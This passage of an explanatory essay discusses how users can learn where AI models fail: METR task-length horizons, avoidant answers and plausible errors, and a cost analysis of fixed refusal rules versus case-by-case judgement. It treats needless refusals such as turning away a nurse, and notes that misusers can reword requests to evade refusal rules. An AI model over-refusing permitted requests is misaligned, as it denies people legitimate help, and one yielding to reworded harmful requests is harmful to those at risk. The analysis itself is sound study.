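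None of these scores measures how simple an error boundary is. The researchers also looked at difficulty, which people might use as a rule for predicting errors. The agents' confidence was a somewhat worse guide to success on harder research tasks, where users were most likely to need it.

### Task length as a blurred boundary

People can often estimate how long a task would take them, so "it fails on long tasks" is a rule they could use. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, describes models by time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours.

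The model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. If the boundary were sharp, the 3-hour and 16-hour horizons would be almost equal. If the decline follows the S-shaped curve that METR fits to such data, these horizons imply that the model reaches 95% success only on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 4 minutes, though both values are rough extrapolations. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set contains too few tasks that long.

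The relevant horizon depends on how harmful a mistake would be. With the payoffs of the assembly-line game, accepting the model's work is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%, so a user should hand over tasks of up to 3 hours and do longer ones herself. If she can check the result easily, she might reasonably hand over tasks of 16 hours and discard the failures.

We can't tell from the horizon why the model succeeds only 50% of the time. It might always complete half of the 16-hour tasks and never the rest, in which case users could look for a second condition, such as the type of software involved, that would make the rule more precise. Or it might complete each task in about half of its attempts, in which case users would do better to run it several times.

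### Fixed rules and judgement

Language models also decline some requests, and users have to learn which ones. Zhou and colleagues classed explicit refusals and answers with no useful content as "avoidant", a separate category from correct and incorrect answers. Early models often avoided questions. Later ones did so less but gave many more wrong answers that looked sensible, and people who checked the answers often overlooked the errors.

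The line between requests a model accepts and those it refuses resembles an error boundary. It can be simple or complicated, it can shift with the wording of a request, and people learn it from examples. A user who knows where the line is can plan around it, which matters most for long tasks, where a refusal halfway through wastes the work already done.

But refusals, unlike most errors, are visible, and developers choose what a model should refuse but not which factual mistakes it makes. A refusal can also be right or wrong. The refusal boundary is therefore closer to a decision boundary, and it has its own error boundary between the requests the model handles properly and those it wrongly refuses or accepts.

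Developers can make refusals predictable with fixed rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, compare the merits of such rules and case-by-case judgement. Suppose a model never says how much of a painkiller is dangerous. Everyone can learn this rule after one refusal, but a nurse who needs the figure for a patient can't get it from the model. A model that judges each case can help the nurse and refuse somebody who seems to be planning harm. It will be right more often, but neither person can be sure beforehand what it will do.

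The choice between a fixed rule and a model's judgment depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests come from people with good reasons and 100 from people who should not get an answer. A rule that refuses every request wrongly refuses 900 and never gives a harmful answer. A model that judges 95% of each group correctly wrongly refuses 45 and gives 5 harmful answers. The rule prevents those 5 harmful answers but adds 855 needless refusals, so it is better only if a harmful answer is more than 171 times as bad as a needless refusal. This may be true of instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, but hardly of most medical questions.

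The calculation leaves out the value of predictability, which could favour either approach. A nurse who knows that the model will refuse can look in a reference book straight away. Someone who wants to misuse the model can learn the rule just as easily, and if it depends on how he words the request, he can reword it. A fixed rule that covers a whole subject is harder to evade this way than a list of forbidden phrases, but it also makes the model refuse more people like the nurse.
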